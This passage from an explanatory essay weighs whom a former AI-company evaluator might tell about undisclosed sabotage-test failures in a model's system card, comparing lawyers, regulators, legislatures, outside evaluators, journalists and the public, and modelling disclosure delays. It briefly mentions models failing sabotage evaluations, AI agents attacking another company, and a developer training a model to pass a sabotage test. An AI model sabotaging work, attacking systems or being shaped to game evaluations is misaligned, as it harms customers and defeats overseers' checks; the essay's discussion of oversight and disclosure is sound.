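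### Six possible recipients

People who can inspect the company's records need the least detail from a former employee, while newspaper readers would need almost every detail and still could not check what they were told.

| Recipient | Can they check the 9 failures? | Can they keep the report private? | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer | No | Yes, with few exceptions | Advise her on what she may say, and write to the company for an unnamed client |
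| A regulator | Yes, with a legal power to demand records and specialists to read them | Usually | Compel the company to correct the card, or penalise it |
| A legislature | Sometimes, through subpoenas | Only if its members choose to | Question executives in public and change the law |
| An outside evaluator | Yes, if it has the logs or can rerun the test | Yes, though an unusual request may give her away | Find out whether the released model still fails |
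| A journalist | Partly, by finding other insiders | Her name, but not the story | Put her question to the company without saying who suggested it |
| The public | No | No | Put pressure on the company |

Unlike other recipients, a lawyer needs to hear the former employee's whole story despite being unable to check any of it. The lawyer's advice depends on details she may never tell anyone else, including what she signed and whether she kept any files. Her legal protection also depends on whom she tells, so she should see a lawyer before deciding whom else to tell.

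*A legislature* can make a company answer in public. On 5 October 2026, Coxon, Daniel Kokotajlo and the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner testified at a New York City Council hearing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the council speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. A council member could have asked any of the representatives how long the runs in a sabotage test lasted.

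The company might not have given a useful answer. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, was asked about researchers the company had dismissed. She replied that she had not been involved and did not know whether they were dismissed for sharing information. She also said that OpenAI has strong policies against retaliation. A company can avoid answering a precise question by sending a witness who does not know the answer. An evaluator who wants a legislature to ask about run length should therefore give its staff the question early enough for them to send it to the company in writing.

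Former employees have told legislators about company inner workings that outsiders could not easily have discovered. Saunders (2024) told the US Senate that the leaders and many key researchers of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling future systems, resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Senators could have followed up by asking OpenAI for its budgets and staffing records. Coxon told the council that "we do not know how to control any AI system yet", a claim that is more alarming but harder to follow up.

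A confidentiality agreement does not normally excuse a witness from answering a subpoena, so some witnesses who want to talk ask a committee to subpoena them. But the evaluator would then no longer decide how much to reveal. If a member asks what the sabotage tasks were, the evaluator may have to request a closed session. Members of Congress can also publish what they learn. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court later held that the Constitution protected what he had done there.

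Even when a journalist protects their names, sources often don't give more detail. In November, Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic feared they would be unable to control unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* summarises the report, which claimed more than two dozen sources. With that many sources, it is believable that the fear is widespread, but the summary contains no claim about a test that an outsider could check. By contrast, the anonymous insiders who said that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days gave the company something it could confirm or deny.

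### From the narrowest recipient to the widest

One proposal is to start with the narrowest audience that is able to act, and to widen it only if that audience fails. This rules out a complaints line whose staff cannot order a new test. After seeing a lawyer, the hypothetical evaluator would go to the company's board committee if she can reach it, then to an outside evaluator or the attorney general, then to a legislature, and finally to the press.

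Critics object that confidential disclosure takes too long. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that events are moving so fast that there often won't be time to wait for governments. A confidential recipient also cannot apply the pressure of public criticism, which he thinks works partly because companies fear that their own staff will conclude they are "the bad guys", making it harder to keep and hire talented people.

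The acceptable delay depends on how likely the confidential recipient is to get the system card corrected. Suppose the model will be on sale for another 180 days, and going to a newspaper today gives the evaluator a 20% chance of getting the company to correct the card at once. Customers would then have an accurate card for an average of 36 days. If she instead gives a confidential recipient 30 days and goes to the newspaper only if that fails, customers will have an accurate card for longer on average if the recipient has more than a 5% chance of success. If she tries several recipients in turn and this takes 120 days, their combined chance of success must be more than 50%.

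These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats every day alike, so it would be a poor guide if a disaster might happen next week. It also assumes the newspaper story would be just as effective after the wait. But it suggests a short delay is easy to justify and a long series of delays is not. She can avoid most of the delay by telling the board committee, the attorney general and an outside evaluator in the same week, since all three can keep her report private.

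Defenders of the proposal reply that early publicity can destroy the chance of a confidential check. Once a story appears, the company's lawyers may tell staff not to talk to outsiders, and the developer could train its model to pass the sabotage test before anyone else runs it. The Astra leak offers some evidence for this worry. OpenAI's search for the source led it to dismiss METR's main technical contact. He denies having been the source, but either way METR lost the person it had relied on at OpenAI.

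Publicity can also make a developer more open. Everybody already knew about the Hugging Face attack when OpenAI let METR and Redwood in, and that probably made the invitation more likely. People wanted an explanation because they had heard that agents had attacked another company. In the other case, the news was about a secret technique, and it led to a search for whoever had revealed it. A former employee who publicly asks about run length is less likely to start such a search than one who publishes a failure rate that only five people knew.

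Security researchers have found a workable compromise for disclosing software flaws. Google's Project Zero privately reports a flaw to the company responsible and normally publishes the details after 90 days, or after 7 if attackers are already using it. Since 2025 it has also announced, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected, but not how the flaw works. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry, and attackers learn very little before then.

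The evaluator could similarly write to the company and the attorney general to say that she will ask about run length in public after 30 days. Her position is weaker than Project Zero's because she cannot demonstrate the flaw and has signed a confidentiality agreement. She should ask her lawyer to word the letter and request only a correction, since a threat to publish with a demand for money attached could look like extortion.

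She can reach a wider audience without disclosing more detail. If 30 days pass without an answer, she can publish the question and disclose the 9 failures only to people who can check them. Giving the failure rate to a newspaper is much harder to justify, and she should do so only if she has good reason to think customers are in serious danger and no confidential recipient will act in time. Even then, she should leave out the sabotage tasks.
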